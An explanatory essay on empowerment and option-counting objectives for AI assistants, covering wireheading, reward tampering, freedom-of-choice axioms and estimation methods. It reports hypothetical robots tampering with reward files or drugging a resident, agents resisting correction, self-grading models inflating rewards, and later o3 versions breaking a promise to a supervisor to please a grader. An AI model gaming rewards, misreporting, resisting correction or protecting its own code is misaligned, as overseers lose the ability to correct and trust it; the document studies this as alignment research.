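| Edit the file | 10 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the reading edits the file, whereas one that uses its present model to predict where each plan would leave the resident frees the door, because it predicts that editing the file would leave the resident stuck.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes this second kind of agent as an answer to the delusion box. The agent first infers a model of its environment from all its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight while he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and this belief matters to him, not anything he can currently see. He would avoid a delusion that stopped him from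 knowing how they were.

It matters that the model takes in the agent's actions as well as its observations. Suppose the household robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the door works and a 10 per cent chance that it is jammed. The resident would have 2 bits if the door works and 1 if it is jammed, so the robot's utility is 1.9 bits. Taping a photograph of an open door over its camera would not raise this figure, because the robot's history would include taping the photograph there. The robot would only lose its means of finding out about the door.

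The hopeful argument is a good answer to the first case of wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own score, but the protection it describes comes from the design of the planner rather than from the options measure. A robot that counted clean floors or paper clips would have the same protection if it judged its plans by its present model. A robot that maximised the reading on an options meter would have none.

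Options may still help in a more modest way, by making the utility function easier to write down. Everitt and Hutter say that the main drawback of agents that maximise the utility of states is that someone has to specify u(*s*), which is hard for a vague aim such as making people happy. A measure of options is a u(*s*) that a designer can specify without a theory of happiness. But Hibbard points out that an agent which learns its own model needs a description of what to look for in it, and fails if nothing in the model fits. To measure options, the description has to pick out the resident and what counts as something the resident does, just as a description for happiness would have to pick out people and their feelings. Hibbard also says that his approach cannot work in every possible environment, and that he supports it with two examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

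### Tampering with the objective itself

An agent that plans with a model might also consider rewriting its objective, such as by replacing "count the resident's options" with "always return 10". Hibbard shows that, under some usual assumptions, an agent would not choose to do this. It would judge the rewrite by its current objective, which would give a low score to a future in which it no longer protects the resident's options. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives separate design principles against tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. Combined, they can prevent both kinds of tampering from becoming *instrumental goals*, which are goals worth pursuing because they serve the main objective.

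By the same reasoning, if the designers discover that they told the robot to count the wrong options and try to correct it, the robot will judge the correction by the wrong count and may resist it. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish agents that take possible changes to their own policy into account from agents that plan as if their policy will never change. An agent of the second kind has no reason to resist correction. It also has no reason to protect itself from damage, so it might leave its computer under a dripping pipe.

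Designers could also keep the reward signal but restrict what the agent may do, as Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. It may take an action only if the rewards it expects to receive afterwards match those implied by its beliefs about utility. Editing the options file fails this test because the robot would be certain of a reading of 10, although it believes that a flat with a jammed door deserves about 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent restricted in this way ranks its actions by the resulting states alone, and the designer does not have to list which actions count as tampering. The proof covers an agent that acts once, and how to give the agent suitable starting beliefs remains an open question.

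### Errors in the model

All these designs rely on the model being right. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The reply is fair, but it understates the problem for a maximiser, which tends to pick the plans that its model overrates. Suppose the model sometimes mistakes a large mirror for a doorway. If the robot hung one in the hall, the model might count eight places the resident could reach instead of four, which would add one bit to the score, and no real alteration to the flat would be as easy. The robot would not be trying to fool itself, because it would actually predict that the resident could walk through the glass, but it would still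 fill the flat with mirrors.

The model can also be wrong about the actions. Cannell notes that the usual formula treats the agent as a black box outside the world that can always send any string of signals, but in reality somebody might unplug the wire that carries them. A robot that defined its actions as the contents of part of its memory would keep counting options it had lost. Cannell therefore argues that the agent needs to model its actions as physical influence on the world. He does not think this should worry safety researchers in particular, since any powerful AI will have to solve the problem to function. That is plausible for large errors, such as the unplugged wire, which would soon make plans fail. It is less convincing for errors about the resident's options, because most of the futures the robot counts will never happen and so will never expose a mistake.

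### When the estimate becomes a training reward

So far the robot has used its estimate of options to choose between plans, but developers could also use the estimate as a reward in training. After each attempt at a task, a program would estimate how many options the user had at the end, and training would make the behaviour that led to high estimates more likely. The estimate is then a signal again, even if the program computes it using the state version of empowerment. This matters especially for *model-free* agents, which learn how much reward to expect from each action without building an explicit model of the world, and so cannot predict that the resident would still be stuck.

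In Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment, 500 rounds of training were enough for models to exploit a reward signal they controlled. Reward far exceeded accuracy when the models summarised news, but they were also trained on two clearer tasks, deciding whether a film review was positive and doing single-digit arithmetic. On film reviews, models that set their own reward overstated their accuracy by only about 0.20, less than a quarter of the figure for summaries. A model can also do the task while inflating its grades, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it got about 75 per cent of its sums right. Africa and Ting suspect that ambiguous tasks are worse because honest work does not reliably earn a good mark, which makes a guaranteed full mark more attractive early in training.

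If they are right, option-based objectives have a problem. Nobody has an answer key for the number of options a person has, so estimating it is more like judging a summary than checking a sum. An assistant that reported how much it had widened the user's options, and was rewarded in training for high reports, would be setting its own reward on an ambiguous task. If the estimate came from somewhere else, the assistant could no longer raise its reward just by inflating its report, but ordinary overconfidence would remain.

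### Learning to please the grader

A more capable model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even without access to its own marks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

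To solve this, they changed what the model believes. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code, while the users or developers prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then write code in different styles, each following its own grader, the difference measures how much the grader's preferences influence the model's code. Documents about the grader alone would not have been enough, since a model that aimed only to please users might have assumed that users liked whatever the grader liked.

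The researchers applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding tests. Their choices between users, developers and a fictional European law changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

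A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could not finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, developers want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developers want the task finished |
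|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The 87 per cent rate was close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of the gap came from the drop to 9 per cent when it believed that the grader valued honesty. Its good behaviour seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

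Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose leanings they knew in advance. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, against 33 in the ordinary version. The method was less successful with a model that they had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The rise during o3's training was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

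The models did not interfere with the grader, so this is not wireheading. Reward training need not produce this behaviour either, since the researchers accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward. But their results make it harder to assume that a model trained on a signal will come to care about what the signal stands for. None of these experiments rewarded a model based on anyone's options, but there is no obvious reason why a grader that estimates options would be an exception. An assistant that had learned to seek high scores from such a grader would pass every test in which the grader's estimate was right, but it might still hang mirrors wherever it expected the grader to count them as doorways.

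### Tampering that leaves options intact

The claim that anyone in a tampered state has few options is often false for an AI. Ring and Orseau note that their reward-maximising agent can still reason and receive other information from the world after it has fixed its reward at 1. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do have to blind themselves, which Ring and Orseau think is closer to human drug use.

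They then considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-maximising agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. It already has all the reward it can get, so it only has to prevent interference. Such an agent would have a strong reason to keep its options open. A household robot with a tampered meter could likewise still go anywhere in the flat that it could before.

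For a person, the crude drug in the resident's tea does reduce options, and the hopeful argument is most convincing there. A harder test is a drug that leaves the resident's muscles, senses and intelligence alone but takes away any will to act. The resident sits contentedly in an armchair all day and never gets up, though they could walk to the kitchen, the telephone or the street.

The resident's empowerment is 2 bits both before and after the drug, because they could still go to any of four places, including the armchair. The formula takes a maximum over what the resident could do, so their actual behaviour does not affect the score. Measuring empowerment over states instead of sensor readings does not help, because the fault is not in the sensors. Judging plans by an accurate model does not help either, since the robot correctly predicts that the resident could walk to the street. This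 kind of wireheading can occur without a false signal, so the first statement in the hopeful argument is also wrong about it.

Even if the drug itself gains the robot nothing, a small side effect could easily give it a reason to administer the drug. Suppose an active resident has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a fall that leaves them unable to go anywhere, while someone who stays in an armchair has no such risk. After a year, the active resident has a 69 per cent chance of still having 2 bits of empowerment, an average of 1.39 bits, while the drugged resident still has 2. A robot that maximised the resident's empowerment a year from now would therefore give them the drug.

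Cannell identifies the underlying fault with a different example. Anybody could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing the right, fairly short string of characters into a computer. Channel capacity counts that money as practically theirs, although they have no feasible way to find the string. He suggests considering only the "likely/possible accessible states". The choice between "likely" and "possible" hardly matters for the cryptocurrency, but it matters a great deal for the drugged resident, because a walk to the street is entirely possible but very unlikely.

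If we choose "likely", we can replace the maximum with the resident's real behaviour. Suppose they used to split their time equally between the four places and now spend 97 per cent of it in the armchair and 1 per cent in each of the others. The mutual information between what they do and where they end up falls from 2 bits to 0.24. This drop reflects the drug's effect, but a healthy person who loves reading in an armchair would get the same low score, and the robot might try to make them leave the chair.

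A better measure would depend on what the resident would do *if* they wanted to reach the street. Goal-attainment power, from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), is one such measure. The keen reader would get up and go, so their score stays high, while the drugged resident would stay put whatever they wanted, so their score falls. The result still depends on how the robot models the drug. If it models the drug as removing the resident's wishes but not their ability to act on a wish, then in that model a resident who wanted to go out would still go, and the score would be the same as before the tea.

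## Which options should count

The drug in the resident's tea did them great harm without lowering their score. A count of options can also reach its maximum when nobody has gained anything, even with no tampering and a perfectly accurate world model.

### Two worthless maxima

Suppose the resident is ill in bed and controls the lights, the telephone and the front door lock from a keyboard with 64 keys. The assistant connects the keyboard to a recorder that stores every keystroke on a disk. Each keystroke can carry log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the resident's empowerment over 100 keystrokes is at most 600 bits. With the recorder, it reaches this limit even under the state version of empowerment, because every sequence of keys leaves a different pattern on the disk.

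As long as the keyboard and the horizon stay the same, no other improvement can then raise the score. Repairing a jammed lock, for example, adds 0 bits. The assistant could disconnect the lights, the telephone and the lock, and the resident would still have 600 bits.

Whoever chooses the description of the state has to decide which differences matter. The obvious repair, leaving out the disk, would also exclude a letter to the resident's daughter, which is a stored record of keystrokes too and may be the most valuable thing the resident can produce. The log and the letter could consist of the same characters on the same disk, and the main difference is that the resident cares about the letter. Including everything is no better, because each keystroke also moves a little air and warms the desk. In a complete physical description of a world without chance, nearly every action therefore leaves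 its own trace, and empowerment is close to its limit everywhere.

A commenter on Cannell's essay about empowerment described a more sinister case, in which an AI forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. With a fixed key, encryption never turns two different messages into the same output, so it loses no information. If the person can enter any of 1,024 codes, and each leads to a different future, their empowerment is 10 bits. But someone who wants one particular future has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of entering the right code, the same chance they would have if the box ignored them and picked a future at random. For them the box is no more useful than the lift with the faulty wiring, which had an empowerment of 0.

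The commenter concluded that most ways of tying each human action to a different outcome do not let people decide the future by their values. The box would also score higher than many arrangements people would prefer, since they might not want anyone to be able to destroy the sun with a typo.

The two cases need different fixes. The resident can produce any recording they like, but the recordings are worthless. The person at the box can't deliberately bring about any particular outcome, even though the outcomes matter enormously.

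### Why simple axioms lead to counting

Economists faced the recorder's problem decades ago, when they tried to measure freedom of choice. They compare *opportunity sets*, sets of options from which a person can choose one. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, takes as given a finite list of all possible options and ranks its non-empty subsets by how much freedom of opportunity each offers. An AI designer cannot take such a list as given, as the disk and the letter show.

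Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity.* Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

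Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they force us to rank sets by the number of options. Suppose one resident can go to the street or the garden, and another can go to the broom cupboard or the boiler room. By the first axiom, {street} and {cupboard} offer equal freedom. By the third, they stay equal when we add the garden to both, so {street, garden} equals {cupboard, garden}. By the first axiom again, {garden} equals {boiler room}, and adding the cupboard to both makes {cupboard, garden} equal to {cupboard, boiler room}. The two residents are therefore equally free. We can swap options one at a time like this to show that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and the second axiom ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

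Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a "naive principle", but empowerment ranks situations in exactly this way in a deterministic world. Anyone who wants a better ranking has to reject at least one of their axioms.

### Bad options and near-duplicates

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. He objected that counting options assigns the same freedom to someone whose three options are bad, awful and gruesome as to someone whose three are good, terrific and wonderful. On his view, we cannot judge how much freedom a set of options offers without knowing how the person values them. The two residents above illustrate this, since hardly anyone would trade the street and the garden for a cupboard and a boiler room.

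Near-duplicate options cause trouble for the third axiom, independence. Pattanaik and Xu discussed an example with a train, a blue car and a red car. Someone who can travel only by train has no choice, and neither does someone who can travel only by blue car, so the first axiom ranks them as equally free. If we then offer both of them a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free. But the first person can now choose between a train and a car, while the second can choose only the car's colour.

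One response is to rank sets of options by both what the person prefers and how much choice they have, as *Ranking Opportunity Sets* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 1994) does. A simple rule of this kind would put one set above another only if its best option is at least as good and it has at least as many options. This rule cannot rank a set with one excellent option against a set of ten mediocre ones. The paper uses *quasi-orderings*, rankings that may leave some pairs unranked. An assistant that had to choose between two unranked sets would need a further rule.

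### Valuing a menu by what one may later want

The economist David Kreps proposed a different approach in 1979, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He asked why somebody would want a larger menu today if they will pick only one item from it later. His answer was that they don't yet know what they will want. The value of a menu *M* is then

V(*M*) = Σ p(*t*) × max over *x* in *M* of u(*x*, *t*)

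where *t* is a possible future taste, p(*t*) is its probability, and u(*x*, *t*) is how much the person would value option *x* if they had that taste.

Suppose an assistant is arranging tomorrow's outing for the resident, who has recovered but may still be tired:

| Outing | Value if energetic (70%) | Value if tired (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 2 |
| Library | 5 | 8 |
| Sewage works | 0 | 0 |

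The park alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the library alone is worth 5.9. A menu with both is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, because the resident can wait to see how they feel before choosing. Adding the sewage works or a second, identical park leaves this at 9.4. A menu of two identical parks and the sewage works has three options but is worth only 7.6. The formula therefore deals with both Sen's objection and duplicates.

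Unlike a count, this formula needs probabilities and values. Kreps showed that if a person's ranking of menus meets certain conditions, they rank menus *as if* they used such a formula. He did not assume that anybody knows the probabilities or values in advance. One condition is that a larger menu is never worse, which may be false for people who choose badly from long menus. Another is that if an addition to a menu gives no extra flexibility, it still gives none after other options are added. But to find out someone's possible tastes, an assistant would have to observe their choices among menus, which is itself a way of learning their preferences.

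POWER, the measure from Turner and colleagues, has much the same structure, with reward functions in place of tastes. The calculation for the three rooms assumed that each state's reward was independent of the others, so two identical parks counted as two chances of finding something good. If the two parks always had the same reward, the second would not increase POWER.

### Measures of diversity

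Another way to handle near-duplicates is to measure how different the options are, as Martin Weitzman did in *On Diversity* (1992). In his measure, each item added to a set contributes its distance from the nearest item already there. If the two cars are 0.1 apart and the train is 1 away from both, then the two cars score 0.1, the train and one car score 1, and all three score 1.1. In larger sets, the total can depend on the order in which we add the items, so Weitzman uses the highest total.

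Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) measures diversity using attributes instead of distances. Each attribute has a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the attributes found in at least one member. If being a car and being a train each have a weight of 5, and being red and being blue each have a weight of 1, the red car and the blue car together score 7, while the train and the red car score 11.

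Diversity does not answer Sen's objection, because a sewage works is very different from a park. It does not necessarily exclude the recorder either. If distance is the number of keystrokes that differ between two recordings, the resident's possible recordings are extremely diverse. A designer therefore has to choose distances or weights that make a change of destination count for much more than a change of character on a disk. That choice is a judgement about what matters to people, although it is much less detailed than a full list of their values.

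### Options a person can find and use

None of these measures deals with the encryption box, whose futures might be both valuable and very different from each other. The person doesn't know which code leads to which future, just as they don't know the string of characters in Cannell's cryptocurrency example. If that string is a 256-bit key, a computer that had tried a trillion keys a second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 10⁴⁷ of finding it. The fortune is only a nominal option, unlike money in the person's own bank account, which they can use.

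Knowledge can turn a nominal option into a usable one without changing empowerment. Suppose the assistant printed a guide to the encryption box that listed the code for each future. The person's chance of getting the future they wanted would rise from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, but their empowerment would stay at 10 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore have no direct reason to label a switch, draw a map or teach anyone to read.

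Cannell notes that nobody can compute channel capacity exactly over long horizons, and that practical approximations might reduce the problem. Du and colleagues used one such approximation for assistance. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* describes it as based on how widely a person's final states vary when they act at random. Random typing would almost never produce the key to the fortune, so the estimate would leave out the fortune. But it would almost never produce a letter to the resident's daughter either, so the estimate would also leave out most of what people can do through skill. It would still include the encryption box, because random codes spread the universe across its possible futures as widely as chosen codes do.

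Heitzig and Potham's measure of goal-attainment power directly accounts for what people know about the AI's actions, what they expect others to do (because of social norms, for instance) and their bounded rationality. The person at the box would score badly because they would fail to reach almost any future they aimed for. Giving them the printed guide would raise their score.

This makes the assistant depend on a model of human psychology, which could be wrong. An assistant that overestimates what people can work out may give them something like the encryption box, while one that underestimates them may see no loss in removing an option it thinks they would never have found. Even a perfect model of what people know would not help with the recorder, because the resident knows exactly which keys produce which recording.

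### The dilemma about values

Option-based objectives appealed to people partly because they don't require anyone to define what is good. But if every distinguishable outcome counts equally, the recorder gets a perfect score. Weighting outcomes by importance instead would require someone to decide what is important, which is the kind of value judgement the approach was meant to avoid.

Advocates often describe the options that should count using a word that already depends on values. Ryo's forum post about optionality describes giving agents the most "meaningfully different" choices, and a commenter replied that we can't tell which choices are meaningful to humans without some notion of human preference. Some supporters concede at least part of this. One, commenting on *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, calls other people's empowerment one of the more exciting developments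 in AI alignment because it might avoid the need to model human values precisely over the long term, but adds the large caveat that some explicit modelling still seems hard to avoid.

Cannell proposes using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, agrees that adding something to empowerment is an improvement, but suspects that if the addition were good enough, empowerment would be unnecessary or even harmful. An AI whose goal was human flourishing could work out for itself that people usually need more options.

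The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim that an AI needs *no* knowledge of human values, but it is less damaging to the claim that offering options requires *less* knowledge. To choose a single outing for the resident, the assistant must know whether the chance that they will be energetic is above or below 6/11 (about 55 per cent), the point where the library overtakes the park. To see that a menu with both is better than the park alone, it need only know that the resident will sometimes prefer the library. It could be badly wrong about how often, or by how much, and still offer the better menu.

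That advantage shrinks when an AI can search through a very large number of options. Suppose it estimates the value of each option with a typical error of 3 points in either direction. Among 1,000 worthless options, the highest estimate would be about 9.7 on average, which is more than the 9.4 for the park and the library. Kreps's formula adds nothing for a worthless option if the values are exact, but if they are estimated, a maximiser could fill the menu with worthless options because, by its estimates, some of them might be valuable.

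### Broad assumptions about goals

One reply is to average over a very wide range of goals instead of choosing values, but the result still depends on what the goals are about. If every possible state of the disk has its own independent reward between 0 and 1, a resident who can press any one of 64 recorded keys has a POWER of 64/65, or about 0.98, compared with 0.80 for a resident who can go to any one of four places. If no goal concerns the disk, the choice of key doesn't affect the reward, and POWER is 0.50. The broad prior (the initial probability distribution over goals) excludes the recorder only if somebody has already decided that people don't have goals about keystroke logs.

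A designer could instead base the prior on goals that people have expressed. This assumes the resident's goals resemble other people's. Such a prior would probably work well for food, money and mobility, but an unusual wish, such as writing letters in a language with few speakers, would get almost no weight.

Cannell replies that the details hardly matter in the long run, because almost all long-term goals call for the same things, such as health, knowledge and wealth. In his exchange with Byrnes, he says that this convergence requires a sufficient gap between when people gain power and when they use it. Even if he is right, the argument supports measuring how useful something is for many goals, which channel capacity does not measure. A log of keystrokes maximises channel capacity but is useful for hardly any goal. The convergence argument is therefore a reason to use something like POWER,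 with a sensible prior, rather than to trust empowerment.

### Language models as judges

A different reply is to let a language model judge which options are worth having. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced this method in *OMNI: Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness* (2023), which Ryo's post lists among its references. They wanted to train agents in worlds with a huge number of possible tasks, most of which are trivial variations on each other or far too hard. A system that favours tasks on which the agent is improving can get stuck on trivial variations, such as collecting slightly different amounts of wood. OMNI considers the agent's improvement too, but it also uses a language model to predict which tasks a person would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. In their experiments, agents trained this way learned more than agents whose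 tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

The reasoning behind OMNI applies to the recorder. Researchers have repeatedly tried to capture what is interesting in a formula, and each time optimising for the formula has produced boring results that score well. Because a language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, it would probably not classify one more keystroke log as a valuable new option. It would also treat the red car and the blue car as near-duplicates without anyone having to set a distance between them.

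But an option can be important without being interesting. Being able to turn on the heating is dull, yet the resident may need it more than anything else in the flat. A designer could ask the model about importance instead, but this assumes that the model's judgement matches this resident's. The judgement would also have to stay reliable when the assistant searches for whatever the judge overrates. OMNI's experiments used the judge to choose training tasks, which is a much less demanding test than having a powerful AI maximise the judge's score. If training rewards the assistant for pleasing the judge, it could learn to seek good ratings, as later versions of o3 did when they sided with their grader.

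This reply also gives up on avoiding values, since the model gets them from the people who wrote its training text. The best reason for the assistant to aim at options, rather than at the outcomes the model judges best, is that mistakes about options often do less harm. If the model wrongly rates the sewage works as a place the resident would enjoy, an assistant that aims at outcomes takes them there, while one that aims at options only adds it to the list, and the resident can go to the park instead. This holds as long as the resident can recognise and refuse a bad option, and adding it has not used up time or money needed for a better one.

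## Estimating options over long horizons

After a designer decides which options count, an assistant has to estimate how many of them a person has. This is easy if the measure looks only a step or two ahead, but most of what people care about takes longer. With four actions, there are 4²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need almost 13 days to check them all for a single starting state. For 40 steps, it would need about 38 billion years.

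### Why exact calculation fails

In a small world without chance, the robot can take a shortcut by listing the states it could reach in one step, then the states it could reach from those, and crossing out duplicates as it goes. In a maze of 100 squares, the list never has more than 100 entries. The shortcut fails when results depend on chance, because two sequences of actions can then lead to the same states with different probabilities. It also fails when there are too many states to list, such as the 10²⁰ possible arrangements of ten objects that could each be in any of 100 places.

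Even an unlimited computer would have to rely on an imperfect world model. If the model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 36 per cent chance of predicting 20 steps in a row correctly and a 5 per cent chance of predicting 60.

*Active Inference* (2026) uses the term *objective empowerment* for the value calculated from how the environment actually works, and *subjective empowerment* for the value calculated from the agent's beliefs about it. The subjective value is too low where the agent's model cannot predict what an action will do, and too high where, for example, the model mistakes a mirror for a doorway. The paper also shows that subjective empowerment rises as an agent explores. An assistant's estimate of the resident's options could therefore rise because the assistant had learned something, even though nothing in the flat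 had changed.

### Small worlds: the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

For small cases, researchers can calculate channel capacity as accurately as they like with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action sequence *a* the same probability.
2. For each sequence, calculate how far its results differ from the average results of all the sequences, in bits: D(*a*) = Σ p(*s′*|*a*) log₂ [p(*s′*|*a*) / p(*s′*)].
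3. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2^D(*a*), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In the example of the robot with three doors to the kitchen and one to the street, each door starts with a probability of 1/4, so the robot ends up in the kitchen 3/4 of the time. D is log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, for a kitchen door and log₂ 4, or 2 bits, for the street door. Step 3 multiplies each kitchen door's probability by 4/3 and the street door's by 4. After rescaling, each kitchen door has a probability of 1/6 and the street door has 1/2, which gives the maximum of 1 bit. One update is always enough to reach the maximum in a world without chance.

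If we stop early, the mutual information found so far is a lower bound on the answer, because the answer is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. The largest value of D is an upper bound. After the first round in the example, we would know the answer is between 0.81 and 2 bits. This makes the algorithm unusually trustworthy, provided the world model is correct.

The method's weakness is its running time, which grows with the number of action sequences multiplied by the square of the number of states (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015, *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). Mohamed and Rezende used it for mazes with up to 400 states, five actions and a horizon of five steps, which gives 3,125 action sequences. With four actions, 20 steps and the same number of states, it would take about 350 million times as long.

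Robots that move smoothly have infinitely many states, so they need a different method. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) assumes that small changes in an action have proportionate effects, and adds noise to the sensor to keep the capacity finite. A standard formula then gives the capacity. The estimate is likely to be too high next to a wall, where a push stops having a proportionate effect. For systems without noise, *C-STEP* (2026) ranks states by the maximum entropy of the next state. It shows that a small, uniform amount of noise would subtract the same quantity from every state's capacity, so the ranking would not change.

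### Guessing the actions from the result

Mohamed and Rezende wanted a method that could handle large worlds and work directly from images. They started from the mutual information between the actions and the resulting state, written as H(*A*) − H(*A*|*S′*). The second term is the hard one to calculate. They therefore trained a neural network, the *decoder*, to look at the starting state and the result and give a probability *q* to each sequence that might have led from one to the other. This produces a *variational lower bound*:

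I(*A*; *S′*) ≥ H(*A*) + E[ log₂ *q*(*A*|*S′*) ]

The two sides are equal if the decoder is perfect, and any mistake makes the right-hand side smaller. In room A, where each of four doors leads to a different room, the true figure is 2 bits. A decoder that assigns a probability of 70 per cent to the correct door and 10 per cent to each of the others gives an estimate of 2 + log₂ 0.7, or 1.49 bits.

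The agent can train the decoder on its own experience, without a world model, and the computation required grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. In the mazes where Mohamed and Rezende could also calculate the exact answer, the estimate was highest in the same places as the exact answer. In one of the larger worlds they tried next, a locked door separated two rooms, and the estimate was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, then near the door. All these experiments used a horizon of five steps, so they show that the method can work with many states but not that it works over long horizons.

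The estimate is also not a strict lower bound in practice. The agent uses a figure from another network, which Mohamed and Rezende fitted by minimising squared error, so the figure can be too high or too low. A decoder that had memorised its training examples would also raise the estimate, because it would seem better than it was.

Even a valid lower bound can mislead a maximiser, because the gap between the bound and the true value varies from place to place. Suppose the resident can reach four places from either the kitchen or the garden, but the decoder was trained on far more data from the kitchen. It might estimate 1.9 bits for the kitchen and 1.2 for the garden, and an assistant maximising that estimate would try to keep the resident indoors.

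Mohamed and Rezende also fix the whole sequence of actions in advance, which hid all of the robot's control in the example of the two landings. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that letting the agent react to events never reduces capacity. Longer horizons give an agent more events to react to, so the underestimate may well grow with the horizon.

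In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to carry out many *skills*, each a way of responding to whatever happens. A classifier then predicted from a later state which skill the agent had been using. The easier the skills were to tell apart, the higher the estimate of the agent's options in the state where they began. A second policy learned to seek out states with high estimates. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, the agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear.

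In theory this estimate is also a lower bound, since an agent may not have learned every skill that a state allows. In tasks with continuous movement, the classifier overfitted badly to the starting states, so Ji and colleagues replaced it with one that measured a slightly different quantity. They also had to choose which options counted. In Crafter, they counted only changes to the agent's inventory, because otherwise an agent could have raised its score by precisely controlling its hunger or learning to damage its health.

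### Measuring influence from people's actual behaviour

An assistant cannot make the resident try out a million sequences of actions, but it can watch what the resident does. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore replaced the maximum over all possible behaviour with people's actual behaviour. They call the result *effective empowerment*:

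E[ Σ γᵗ I(*aₜ*; *s*⁺ | *sₜ*) ]

Here *aₜ* is the person's action at time *t*, and *s*⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. Each extra step multiplies the probability by γ, so *s*⁺ is about ten steps ahead on average when γ is 0.9. Because of the sum, the assistant's objective also includes how much influence the person will have later.

They estimate this by *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to pick out the state that really followed a situation from states that followed other situations. One network receives the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action, and another receives the same inputs except the person's action. If the first is much better at identifying the real future, the person's action must contain information about it. For example, suppose the resident turns left to the kitchen half the time and right to the garden half the time.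 Someone who knows the resident turned left gives the kitchen a probability of 1, and someone who doesn't gives it 1/2. The difference between the two networks' scores is then log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

This method can go wrong in several ways:

- *It misses unused options.* As with the keen reader in the armchair, the estimate is low for a resident who could go elsewhere but prefers not to.
- *It can count prediction as influence.* Suppose the resident hums a tune before going to the garden. The humming changes nothing, but it reveals the resident's plans, so it raises the estimate.
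- *It has an unknown offset.* Myers and colleagues treat this offset as a constant, which would not affect a comparison between two plans. A later derivation by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, allows the offset to depend on the situation and the action. If it does, it can change which plan looks better, in either direction.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, if γ is close enough to 1, the square root of a person's effective empowerment is at most β/e times the average reward they obtain, where β measures how reliably they choose good actions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least some reward. The theorem assumes that the person might have any goal, with the possible rewards spread evenly over the states, and that some behaviour could lead from the starting point to every state. It also assumes that people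 choose an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. The theorem sets only a minimum on reward, so a person with low effective empowerment may still be getting everything they want.

In one experiment, the assistant moved blocks out of the way so that a simulated person could reach a goal on a grid. With two blocks, the new method did about as well in the end as Du and colleagues' method, which bases its estimate on random actions. With five or more blocks, the new method did much better, and Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

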